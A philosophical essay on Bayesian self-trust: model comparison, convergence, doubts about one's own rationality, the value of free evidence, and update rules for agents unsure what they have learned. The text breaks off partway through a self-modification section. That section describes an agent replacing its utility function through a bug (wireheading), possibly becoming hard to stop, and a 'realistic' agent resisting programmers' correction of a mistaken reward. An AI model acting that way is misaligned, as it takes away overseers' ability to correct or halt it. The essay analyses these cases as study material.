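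Multiplying the forecasts the model makes along the way, using the rule (r + 1)/(n + 2), gives the same number. If the tail comes last, the forecasts for the nine heads are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 9/10, and their product is 1/10. The model then gives the tail a probability of 1/11, so the full product is 1/110. Under the logarithmic score, the total penalty is minus the logarithm of this product, so the model with more evidence always has the lower total penalty, here 4.7 compared with 6.9 for the fair coin.

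A forecaster who starts with equal credence in both models multiplies the odds by 1024/110, or about 9.3, in favour of the unknown bias. Her credence in that model rises to 90%, and she gives the next toss an 80% chance of landing heads. Ordinary conditionalization does this, so she needs no separate procedure for choosing between models. It can also favour the less flexible model. If five of the ten tosses had landed heads, the evidence for the unknown-bias model would have been 1/2772, and the odds would have moved in favour of the fair coin by a factor of 2.7.

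Suppose instead that a forecaster's prior contains only the fair coin. She gave nine or more heads a chance of about 1.1%, so she considers the result luck and still gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss. If someone offers her the other model's forecast of 10/12, she expects a Brier penalty of 0.36 from it and 0.25 from her own. If the coin actually lands heads nine times in ten, the true averages are 0.09 and 0.25, so switching would greatly improve her forecasts. But her own beliefs give her no reason to switch. Another person can see that her model fits badly, but only by giving some credence to a model she has ruled out.

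### Certain of finding the truth

Some theorems related to Dawid's apply to hypotheses about the whole sequence of observations. Belot objects that these theorems force Bayesians to be arrogant.

Confidence is reasonable for some questions. If a forecaster is learning a coin's bias and started with some credence near every possible value, her estimate will, with probability 1, approach the true value, whatever it is. Belot objects that she must be equally confident about questions that seem designed to defeat her.

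One such question is whether an endless string of 0s and 1s, revealed one digit at a time, eventually falls into a repeating pattern, as the digits of a fraction do. No finite amount of data can settle this. Suppose an agent gives half its credence to the digits being random coin tosses, which have no chance of repeating forever. It spreads the other half over a list of all the repeating strings, giving nine tenths of that half to the first string, nine hundredths to the second, and so on.

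An opponent who chooses the digits can keep this agent changing its mind forever by alternating between two tactics. Each digit halves the weight on random tosses. If the opponent keeps following one of the repeating strings, that string keeps its full weight, and the agent becomes nearly certain that the digits repeat. If the opponent instead chooses each digit to contradict the most likely remaining string, the weight on repeating strings falls by a factor of at least nine with each digit, and the agent soon favours random tosses.

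Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many strings. If a prior is open-minded, meaning that further data could always push its answer either way, it fails on a typical string. "Typical" is a technical term from topology, which a game can illustrate. Two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a string. The second player can make sure that the agent fails on the completed string, whatever the first player does. Yet the agent assigns a total probability of zero to the strings on which it fails.

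Belot objects that a person could reasonably choose a prior and still think the data might form a string on which that prior fails, while Bayesian theory makes this combination incoherent. He does not blame Bayesians for the failures themselves, since other methods fail on similar strings. Changing the prior doesn't help, because a new prior that gives a little credence to some of the strings on which the old one failed will fail on infinitely many others.

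How much this matters depends on whether topologically typical strings should be given any credence. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), by Jessica Cisewski and colleagues, argues that Belot's standard defeats itself because it requires extreme opinions. In a string that is typical in Belot's sense, the proportion of 1s swings back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to 0 and then to 1. Someone who let typicality guide her credences would have to expect this of every coin before tossing it. This seems to me a good reason not to treat Belot's typical strings as likely, though it does not explain why an agent should give them probability exactly zero.

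Elga's *Bayesian humility* (2016) replies to Belot by dropping countable additivity, which the convergence theorems assume. This is the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. A fair lottery over all the whole numbers breaks the rule, because each ticket has a probability of zero but some ticket is sure to win. Leonard Savage and Bruno de Finetti, who developed much of subjective Bayesian theory, required the rule only for finite lists. Elga shows that an agent who follows their weaker rule can doubt that its opinions will converge to the truth, or even be certain that they won't.

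Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, argue that this is not really modesty. In Elga's example, the agent considers whether the proportion of 1s settles at 0.9, and gives probability 1 to becoming more and more certain of the wrong answer. Gong and colleagues call such credences deceptive. The agent cannot tell whether it is approaching certainty in a truth or a falsehood, and it makes the same decisions either way, so its initial admission that it might be deceived never affects what it does.

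They also examine a prior that mixes an ordinary prior with a second component, added to make the agent less sure of success. This component assigns all its probability to the opening digits of one particular string. Once the data depart from that string, the component's probability falls to zero, and the agent is left with the ordinary prior and its usual confidence.

Elga's agent is sure that its opinion is heading for the wrong answer, but it never has a reason to plan to believe the opposite. After any given number of digits, there are only finitely many possible records, and the agent's probabilities average in the normal way over a finite list. So for any particular day, it still expects ordinary updating to give the most accurate opinion it could hold on that day, and its doubts concern only the infinite limit.

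### Doubting one's own reasoning

The forecasters so far have doubted their luck or their models, but not their ability to reason. An ideal agent makes no reasoning errors, but whether it should be sure of that is a separate question.

Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, uses "modesty" to mean uncertainty about whether one is rational, which differs from Lewis's sense. In Carr's example, Jane has a credence of 0.5 in some hypothesis. A reliable friend tells her that her tea almost certainly contained agnosticillin, an imaginary drug that makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence without their noticing. Jane has not taken the drug and is perfectly rational, but Carr thinks Jane should still be unsure whether 0.5 is the right credence.

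Jane need not change her credence, because she has no more reason to think it too low than too high. Suppose she thinks the right credence is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. She expects a Brier penalty of 0.25 if she stays at 0.5, and 0.21 if she could find out the right credence and adopt it. She is modest in Carr's sense, because she believes some other number would probably do better than hers. She is also immodest in Lewis's sense, because she expects any other specific number she can name to do worse.

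Doubt about one's own reasoning is harder to reconcile with coherence when the belief is about logic. *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (Christensen 2007) describes a logician who proves a theorem, checks the proof several times, and then hears that a friend has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it, and the only symptom most of them notice is sweaty palms. The logician's palms are sweating. Christensen argues that the logician should become less confident in the theorem, even if she belongs to the unaffected 1% and her proof is perfect. But coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth. Jane's doubts could cancel out because her credence might have been too high or too low, but a credence of 1 can only be too high, so any doubt about it lowers it.

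Christensen thinks a perfect reasoner would have no good grounds for being certain that she is perfect, so she could not justifiably avoid the problem that way. A spotless record does not show that her next inference will be sound, and some impairments are impossible to notice from the inside. She also cannot establish her reliability by counting the theorems she has proved, because she would have to assume that each proof was correct. That would be like testing a car's fuel gauge against its own reading.

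Jordan Howard Sobel argued that an ideal agent would be certain of its own coherence, mainly because an ideal mind would be fully integrated and self-possessed. Christensen answers that such a mind would still not hold beliefs without good grounds. Sobel also noted that a bookmaker could exploit an agent that doubted its own coherence. The agent would agree to pay the bookmaker a sum if it is coherent, in return for a large enough payment if it is not. Since it is in fact coherent, it loses. Christensen replies that the agent loses because of a fact about itself that it was reasonably unsure of, as people often do when they bet, and that logic alone does not guarantee the loss.

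Christensen concludes that ideals of rationality can conflict. An agent should respect logic, follow its evidence about its own reliability, and match its confidence in its conclusions to its confidence in the reasoning behind them. An agent with limited information may be unable to do all three at once. An ideal Bayesian agent, as usually defined, keeps its credence of 1 in the theorem even if it hears that the coffee was drugged. It therefore sees no point in rechecking the proof, although a less coherent logician would have good reason to do so once the drug wore off.

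Carr reaches a related conclusion about accuracy-first epistemology, which tries to derive all the rules of rational belief from the pursuit of accuracy. Carr assumes that an ideal agent knows how to measure accuracy and which decision rule to use in pursuing it. Such an agent can deduce which priors and update rules are rational, so it cannot doubt that its own are rational. Carr suspects that the accuracy-first approach may be unable to account for such doubts, and allows that this may count against the approach.

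Carr allows for an agent that is unsure what its evidence is. In standard accounts, which assume that the agent will know what it has learned, the agent plans a response to each thing it might learn. Carr drops that assumption by representing the evidence the agent responds to separately from the facts about evidence that it has beliefs about. In this framework, a rational agent may be unsure whether its credences fit its evidence, but need not be.

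## An agent offered free evidence, and one unsure what it has learned

Whether a forecaster should look at a satellite photograph before making her forecast and whether she should want a different update rule both depend on what she expects her current rule to do with the evidence.

### The value of free evidence

Suppose a ball is in box A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in box B, and an agent wins 10 units of utility if it names the right box. Without further evidence, it names A and expects to win 6. Someone offers it a free test that points to the right box 80% of the time, whichever box that is. If the test points to A, the probability of A rises to 0.48/0.56, or 86%, and the agent names A. If the test points to B, the probability of B rises to 0.32/0.44, or 73%, and the agent names B. The agent wins whenever the test is right, so before taking the test it expects to win 8.

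The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility. The proof first splits each act's expected utility by test result. For example, the probability that the ball is in A and the test points to A is 0.48, which contributes 4.8 to the expected utility of naming A.

| | Test points to A | Test points to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name A | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
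| Name B | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Name the better box for each result | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8 |

An agent that chooses without the test must pick one row for both columns, and the best single act is worth 6. An agent that waits for the result can pick the larger number in each column. It could still name the same box either way, so waiting can't be worth less than the best single act. Waiting is worth more unless one act is at least as good as the others in every column. If the test were right only 55% of the time, naming A would be better whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing.

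The same reasoning covers any finite number of acts, states and results. Write P(Hᵢ & Eₖ) for the probability that the state is Hᵢ and the result is Eₖ, and uᵢⱼ for the utility of act j in state Hᵢ. Then

value of choosing now = maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ & Eₖ) uᵢⱼ

value of looking first = Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ & Eₖ) uᵢⱼ

The only difference is whether the agent picks one best act for all results or the best act for each. *Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow) compares this to letting a government set taxes state by state instead of imposing one system on the whole country. The government can still give every state the same system, so the extra freedom can't reduce the total.

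The theorem is about expectations, so evidence can still mislead in a particular case. There is a 12% chance that the ball is in A and the test points to B, in which case the agent loses a prize it would have won without the test.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Others had already found much of the answer. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) draws attention to a 1931 paper in which Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, compared a gambler who knows more about a series of events with one who knows less. She showed that the better-informed gambler's expected gains are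 at least as large. Leonard Savage proved a version of the theorem in 1954.

Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that Ramsey plotted the value of the best available act against the probability of some unknown fact and showed that the curve bends upwards. For the two boxes, the value is 10 times the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of A, so the graph is a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5. The test moves p from 0.6 to either 0.86 or 0.27. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.6. But the best bet is worth 8.6 at the first and 7.3 at the second, and the weighted average of those values is 8. A straight line between two points on such a curve never passes below the curve, so the agent can't expect to lose by looking.

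### What the theorem assumes

Good's proof relies on five assumptions:

- The evidence costs nothing, including in enjoyment. In the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader who finds out who the villain is in a crime novel no longer wants to read it, so the information is not really free.
- Looking does not change what the acts would achieve. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure. A predictor who sets the prizes according to whether the agent will look also breaks this assumption.
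- The agent is certain that it will conditionalize on the evidence and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. He should not bother to look.
- The agent has a single exact probability for each state.
- Exactly one of the possible results is true, and the agent will learn that one.

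The third assumption is a strong form of self-trust, meaning the agent's confidence that its later reasoning and choices will be good. Skyrms shows that a weaker condition on the agent's later beliefs is enough. The agent's present probability for a claim, given that it will later assign the claim a probability of 0.8, should also be 0.8, and likewise for every other value. The theorem then holds however the agent's beliefs change, even if it observes nothing and only thinks the matter over.

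If an agent has a range of probabilities instead of a single number, the theorem can fail. Good raised this problem in 1974 and credited it to Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed, and a bet on heads costs 4 and pays 10, for an expected profit of 1. The agent has no idea whether a stranger is left-handed, so it allows every probability from 0 to 1. A friend offers to say whether "the coin landed heads" and "the stranger is left-handed" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, the probability of heads becomes the probability that the stranger is left-handed, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is the same if they don't match. An agent that judges each bet by its worst case would take the bet now but refuse it after hearing either answer, so it would rather not be told. An ideal Bayesian agent doesn't face this problem because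 it has exact probabilities.

### No better rule for updating

Good took conditionalization for granted. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued for it by proving that it is the update rule with the highest expected accuracy. Schoenfield sets out their argument and its limits in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2017).

An update rule assigns one set of credences to each thing the agent might learn, so it can't require different credences in situations where the agent has learned the same thing. This excludes the most accurate policy, which is to be certain of every truth. The agent should therefore group the possibilities by what it would learn in each, and choose one set of credences for each group. By a strictly proper scoring rule, the best credences for a group are those the agent gets by conditionalizing on being in that group.

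In the box example, the agent expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 for the claim "the ball is in A" if it ignores the test. If it becomes certain of whatever the test indicates, it expects a penalty of 0.20, because the test is wrong a fifth of the time. If it conditionalizes, it expects 0.16, and no other rule based on the test does better.

An agent in this position cannot expect to improve its reasoning by replacing its update rule. But to be in this position, it must be certain in advance that it will learn a given proposition if and only if that proposition is true, so it always knows exactly what it has learned. If it learns E, it becomes certain of E. Since it was already certain that E would be true only if it learned E, it also becomes certain that it learned E.

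Everyday learning often seems to break this condition. Someone who turns on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could be raining there without her hearing about it. Perhaps she learns only about her own experience, for example that she seems to hear a report of rain. Schoenfield replies that people can miss features of their experience too. The listener might hear the reporter's British accent without noticing it.

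### Learning without knowing what one has learned

Suppose a pointer is at 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and an agent takes a quick look at it. If the pointer is at 1, the agent learns only that it is at 1 or 2. If the pointer is at 3, the agent learns only that it is at 2 or 3. If the pointer is at 2, the agent learns nothing. The agent conditionalizes perfectly on what it learns.

| True position | What the agent learns | New credence in "2" | Brier penalty for "2" |
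|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 0.25 |

The agent knows this table. If it also knew that it had learned "1 or 2", it could work out that the pointer was at 1. But its evidence is only that the pointer is at 1 or 2. If the pointer were at 2, the agent would have learned something else, so it can't be sure what it has learned.

Before looking, the agent has a credence of 1/3 that the pointer is at 2 and expects a Brier penalty of 0.22 for that credence. It can calculate that looking will raise its average credence to 4/9, although the pointer will be at 2 only a third of the time. Looking will also raise its expected penalty to 0.31.

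Suppose a bet costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the pointer is at 2. The agent would decline the bet without looking. After looking, it would buy the bet if the pointer were at 1 or 3, and lose 0.40 in either case. If the pointer were at 2, it would decline and miss its only chance to win. It therefore expects to lose about 0.27 by looking, so it should either refuse the free evidence or respond to it in another way.

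Looking can still help the agent for other purposes. It lowers the expected total of the agent's penalties for "1", "2" and "3" from 0.67 to 0.56. If the agent had to name the position to win a prize, and picked at random among the positions it had not ruled out, looking would raise its chance of winning from 1/3 to 4/9. It should refuse to look only when its decision depends on a claim like "2".

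The example is a small version of one by Timothy Williamson about a clock with a single hand and no markings. Ahmed and Salow give the clock 60 positions and suppose that a glance narrows the hand's position down to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, for instance, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so the agent becomes two-thirds confident that the hand is at an even number, although 53 is odd. Wherever the hand is, a glance will lead the agent to favour the wrong answer.

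Ahmed and Salow then offer the agent two bets, each costing 60 cents. One pays a dollar if the number is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. The agent buys neither if it doesn't look, but it knows beforehand that it is certain to buy the losing one if it does. Ahmed and Salow conclude that "look before you leap" is good advice only when looking lets one make one's act depend on the answer to a question.

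An obvious objection is that a perfect reasoner would notice how its own credences had changed. If the agent watching the pointer noticed that it had ruled out position 3, it could infer that the pointer was at 1. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, describes this as the natural reply for internalists, who think that evidence always includes the fact that it is one's evidence. Externalists deny that it always does. Ahmed and Salow leave this dispute open and argue only that Good's theorem is not a platitude if it depends on a controversial view of perception.

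Ahmed and Salow use an ancient story about a dog to explain how an agent could act on a credence without knowing that it has it. The dog is following a scent and comes to three paths. It finds no scent on two of them and runs down the third. The dog acts sensibly on its belief, even if it doesn't know that it has beliefs.

Another objection is that a glance at the clock would make the agent most confident in the true position, with perhaps 80% credence in 52 and 10% in each neighbour. It would then bet correctly, and looking would be worthwhile. But an agent that starts with equal credence in every position can't reach those numbers by conditionalizing on "51, 52 or 53", which would leave the three equally likely. So the objection is that Ahmed and Salow have misdescribed what the agent learns. That may well be true of people looking at clocks, but it doesn't show what an agent should do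 if its evidence does have the structure they describe.

### Deliberate self-delusion

Bernhard Salow found a worse consequence, which Gallow explains with a game of cups. A ball is under cup 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the agent will learn either that it is not under 1 or that it is not under 3. Conditionalizing on either one raises the agent's credence that the ball is under cup 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, so the agent knows in advance that this credence will rise.

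An agent could use this to convince itself of anything it liked. Suppose it wants to believe that it is popular, but its credence is only 1/3. It asks a friend who knows the truth to put the ball under cup 2 if it is popular, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between cup 1 and cup 3. The friend then shows the agent an empty cup, always cup 1 or cup 3. The agent's credence that it is popular rises to 1/2. Further rounds raise it to 2/3, 4/5 and then 8/9, whether or not the agent is popular.

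The trick works only if the agent learns that cup 1 is empty without learning that it has learned this. In an ordinary game, the agent would know which cup its friend had shown it. If the ball is under cup 2, the friend might show either of the others, so the chance of seeing cup 1 is only 1/2. If the ball is under cup 3, the friend has to show cup 1. An agent that knows it has seen cup 1 therefore keeps its credence in cup 2 at 1/3.

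Salow concludes that agents can't have evidence of this kind. Gallow thinks they can, but concludes that they shouldn't conditionalize on it. Gallow argues that an agent that knows its credence will rise to 1/2 should raise it now. But if it did, conditionalizing would raise its credence again, to 2/3.

### Updating on having learned something

Schoenfield's solution is that an agent that learns P should conditionalize on "I learned P" instead of on P. Matthias Hild had proposed the same rule in 1998. The rule always satisfies the condition that Greaves and Wallace's proof requires, because exactly one proposition is the strongest thing the agent learns. Their proof therefore shows that this rule has the highest expected accuracy, even when the agent's evidence does not settle what that evidence is. When the agent knows what it has learned, the rule gives the same credences as conditionalizing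 on P.

Under the new rule, the agent always identifies the pointer's position, so its expected penalty is zero. It learns "1 or 2" only when the pointer is at 1, so conditionalizing on having learned "1 or 2" makes it certain that the pointer is at 1. The other positions work the same way. Before looking, the agent expects this rule to do better than conditionalization. A coherent agent that makes no mistakes therefore seems able to improve itself by its own standards.

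But it is suspicious that a blurred glance could make the agent certain of the exact position. Aaron Bronfman had objected to a similar rule because he thought we should compare only rules the agent can competently carry out. Schoenfield replies that an ideal agent is ideal at processing information, and that working out "I learned P" from P is just another operation on P. Ordinary conditionalization already requires the agent to be certain of everything P entails, which no person could manage either.

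This reply is not fully convincing. An agent that has P can derive everything P entails from P alone. But in these cases P doesn't entail "I learned P", so the agent needs some reliable connection between what it has learned and what it does next. Schoenfield concludes only that if the rational rule is the one with the highest expected accuracy, then a rational agent must be certain of what it has learned. Someone who denies that a rational agent needs this certainty can reject the idea that rational updating means maximising expected accuracy.

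In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) defends conditionalization by asking when an agent has to carry out a plan. Suppose a poker player plans to raise the bet if she has the best hand. She does have it, but she can't see the other players' cards and has good reason to think she is losing. She is not irrational if she doesn't raise, because she hasn't learned that her plan applies. In the same way, an agent that has learned P, but not that it learned P, has to carry out its plan for P but not its plan for having learned P. The best plan for P is to conditionalize on P.

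This is a good answer to what the agent should believe after it has looked. But beforehand, the agent still expects conditionalizing to make it less accurate about "2" and to lose it money on the bet. An agent that can modify itself could also install a mechanism that produces the better credences directly, and would then have no plan to remember or carry out.

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that conditionalization is a bad plan but a good disposition. In one example, a friend is buying a red or a spotted salamander and likes to make your beliefs come true. If you are sure it will be red, she buys the red one, and if you are undecided, she tosses a coin. If you learn only that the pet is a salamander, it seems rational to put the chance of red at 50%. But as a plan, this is worse than becoming certain it is red, which would guarantee perfect accuracy. Horowitz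 concludes that we should not judge update rules by how well they would turn out if someone carried them out. That may be right about rationality, but an agent that cared only about accuracy and could choose its own future beliefs would still have a reason to choose certainty.

### Rules for an agent that makes slips

If the agent can't reliably tell what it has learned, it can't reliably follow a rule that depends on that information. Gallow compares such an agent to someone in a closed room with a screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and she tries to press the matching button. The button she presses sets her credences on a display outside. Her hands shake, so she sometimes presses a neighbouring button without realising it. She can't control which button she presses, but she can choose in advance what each button will do.

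Suppose she presses the right button 80% of the time and each neighbour 10% of the time. Gallow's rule is that button 2 should give 80% credence to the screen having shown 2, and 10% each to 1 and 3. In general, the new credence in any claim φ is

C₂(φ) = Σₙ C(φ | the screen showed n) × C(the screen showed n | she pressed button 2)

where C is her credence beforehand, and similarly for the other buttons. Her expected Brier penalty for "the screen showed 2" is 0.19 if she ignores the screen. It is 0.10 if each button makes her certain of its own number, and 0.085 under Gallow's rule.

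Gallow's rule also prevents self-delusion. The average of the credences the agent might end up with, weighted by how likely she is to press each button, always equals her starting credence. If she is certain that she will press the right button, the rule is the same as Schoenfield's, so Zendejas Medina regards it as a rule for fallible agents, not an answer for an ideal one. The rule also relies on each button setting exactly the credences she chose for it. If the buttons could fail too, she would have to allow for those errors.

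Sometimes a fallible agent should plan to conditionalize after all. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, distinguish the best rule to follow from the best rule to plan to follow. They consider a clock with 12 positions and an agent whose guess is equally likely to be the true position or either neighbour. If the agent plans to be certain of the true position, it will be certain of the wrong one two times in three. Its expected Brier penalty, summed over all positions, is 1.33, compared with 0.92 if it doesn't look. If it plans to conditionalize on the true position and its two neighbours, it will often use the wrong set of three, but its expected penalty falls to 0.67, the lowest of any plan.

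Isaacs and Russell's other example has the opposite result. Someone is waiting in a café for an old friend, and the next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a stranger who looks similar. She always recognises her friend, but she mistakes the stranger for her friend half the time. Suppose she plans to be certain if it is her friend and to stay at 50% if it is not. When the stranger comes in, she will still be certain half the time that it is her friend, so her expected Brier penalty is 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from not looking. The best plan is to be only two-thirds confident when it is her friend, and certain that it is a stranger when it is a stranger. This limits her confidence when she mistakes the stranger for her friend, and cuts the expected penalty to 0.17.

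The possibility of slips therefore doesn't make conditionalization the better plan in general. Suppose the agent watching the pointer correctly identifies what it has learned 90% of the time, and otherwise mistakes it for one of the other two possibilities at random. If it becomes certain of the position that matches its guess, its expected penalty for the claim "2" is 0.07. If it tries to conditionalize, its expected penalty is 0.30. Becoming certain remains the better plan for that claim as long as the agent is right more than about 60% of the time.

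Something similar holds wherever Schoenfield's rule and conditionalization differ. An agent that is certain that it will identify its evidence correctly expects Schoenfield's rule to do better. A tiny chance of error changes the expected penalties only slightly, so an agent that is nearly certain should still prefer to update as if it had identified its evidence correctly. How close to certain it must be depends on the case.

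An agent that never made a slip could reach a penalty of zero with the pointer. But it would then respond differently to each of the three positions without fail, so it would be hard to argue that a glance from position 1 had taught it only "1 or 2".

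## Agents free to rewrite their own policy or goals

An agent that always knows what it has learned cannot expect any update rule to be more accurate than conditionalization. It might still want to change its goals or how it acts on its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues modeled an agent that can change either at any time, and worked out when it would.

### Actions that choose the next policy

At each step in the model, the agent acts on the world and chooses its next policy. The world responds with a percept, which is what the agent observes, and the new policy then picks the next action. In a second version, the agent instead chooses its next utility function and then acts to maximise it. This gives the agent nearly as much freedom, because any pattern of behaviour maximises a utility function that gives full utility for following the pattern and none for departing from it.

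The agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and gives less weight to later steps. Its discount factor, γ, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, its total discounted utility is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.

Everitt and colleagues also assume modification independence, which means that the agent's utilities and predictions depend only on its actions in the world and its observations, not on which policies or utility functions it has installed. A rewrite can therefore affect the world only by changing what the agent does later, and the agent neither likes nor dislikes rewriting itself as such.

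### Three ways to value a rewrite

Whether an agent wants a rewrite depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and which policy it expects to follow. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. Leaving out some indices, they value an action as follows, where E is the average over possible percepts and V is the value of all later steps:

hedonistic: E[new utility + γ × V(old policy)]

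ignorant: E[old utility + γ × V(old policy)]

realistic: E[old utility + γ × V(new policy)]

The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes its behaviour will stay the same. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how a rewrite will change its behaviour.

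In one of their examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it plays one game per step, gets 1 for each win and 0 otherwise, and wins 60% of its games. After the replacement it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it would win only 5%. With γ at 0.9, the three agents value their options like this:

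| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for it in every situation, since no other policy can be worth more than the maximum. They warn that, in the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, and people might find it hard to stop the agent. But the change is not an improvement by the agent's own standards as defined earlier, because its present utility function assigns the replacement a value of only 1.05.

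The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may or may not type the command. It mistakenly expects to keep winning 60% of its games after it has stopped trying to win.

The realistic agent refuses to rewrite its own policy or goals. It is the one that corresponds to an ideal Bayesian agent, if the ideal agent knows what its rewrites would do.

### Nothing to gain from a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by its original utility function.

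Suppose the chess player considers a policy that would make a losing move after one particular reply from its opponent. The new policy does worse than the present one after that reply, and can at best equal it after any other, because the present policy is already optimal. The model assumes that the agent gives every possible percept a nonzero probability, so the new policy has a lower expected utility and the agent won't install it. Any policy it does install must therefore play optimally at the next step. The same argument applies to each later step, because modification independence ensures that earlier rewrites don't change how much the agent can still achieve.

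The theorem covers only situations that the agent can reach. The agent might install a policy that would play terribly from some position, as long as its own earlier moves rule that position out.

An agent that already chooses optimally does not expect to do better by rewriting itself, because under its current policy it can still take any useful action that a new policy would lead it to take later. Being allowed to rewrite itself therefore neither helps nor harms it.

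Hibbard (2012) had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Hibbard's agent never changes its policy, provided that it would do so only for a strict gain and that its environment can neither read nor alter its program. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that its rewrites are still harmless. They point out that Hibbard's result would hold even for an ignorant agent, which would never rewrite its policy because it would see no strict gain in doing so.

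Hibbard also explains why the agent doesn't rewrite its model of the world in this way. If it used its present model to predict how well a different model would do, it would be assuming the present one was right. It has to judge models instead by how well they fit its past observations, and ordinary learning already does that. This matches the earlier conclusion that a coherent forecaster cannot name a better set of probabilities than her own.

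The theorem does not guarantee that the original utility function is a good one. Suppose the programmers meant to reward wins but rewarded captured pieces by mistake. If they tried to correct this, a realistic agent would expect to capture fewer pieces afterwards, so it would resist. The agent might also remove useful parts of its own design. Programmers sometimes make a learning agent try random actions so that it doesn't settle too early on a false picture of the world. If the agent expects these experiments to lower its utility overall, it will want to rewrite itself without them. The theorem does not apply in this case because the agent's first policy was not optimal by its own standards, and the rewrite could actually make it do worse.

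### Which errors get worse

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extend the model to slightly imperfect agents. They consider agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal act, and agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too low a discount factor.

Only errors of choice can get worse through self-modification. Suppose the agent's first policy falls short of the best possible expected total by at most ε. At step t, its expected loss over the rest of its life, compared with the best it could still do, is at most

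min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

A loss of δ that begins at step t shrinks to γ^(t−1) × δ when discounted to the first step. That amount cannot exceed ε, so δ cannot exceed ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is the most any agent could lose.

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.1 at the first step, about 1 at step 23, and 10, the maximum possible loss, from step 45. An agent can actually lose that much. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each step it works and 0 for each step it idles. It works for 44 steps, installing a new policy each time, and the last of these policies idles forever. Discounted to the first step, the lost reward is only 0.9^44 × 10, or 0.097, so the first policy is within its permitted error.

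So the agent has lost almost nothing by its original standards. But the decline matters to someone who cares about step 45 as much as step 1 and gave the agent a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

The other imperfections do not grow. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function that chooses perfectly will choose successors that serve the same slightly wrong function, so the error stays the same size. If its utility at each step is wrong by at most ε, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) from any point onwards. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, this is 0.2 out of a possible 10. If instead its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by at most ε, the limit is

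2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

or about 1.7 for the same numbers. These limits are the same whether or not the agent can rewrite itself.

Tětek and colleagues give worst cases, and say that not every agent with errors of choice will decline like this. Their comparison also assumes that an agent that can't rewrite itself stays within ε of the best at every step. But a fixed policy that works for 44 steps and then idles would be just as close to optimal when measured from the start. So the danger comes from checking only the first policy and trusting it to choose the rest.

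They ask whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. In their model this knowledge might not help, because the agent could make the same kind of error when deciding how to account for its errors.

### A predictor that reads the program

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, drop this assumption. They put the program of an agent modelled on AIXI inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. One of their environments deletes the program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. An agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact will stop taking that action once it thinks such an environment is likely enough, and so will never find out whether the danger has passed.

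A rewrite can be worthwhile if something can predict what the agent would do, even if the environment never alters the agent's program. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails.

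| What the agent would do on tails | Heads | Tails | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |

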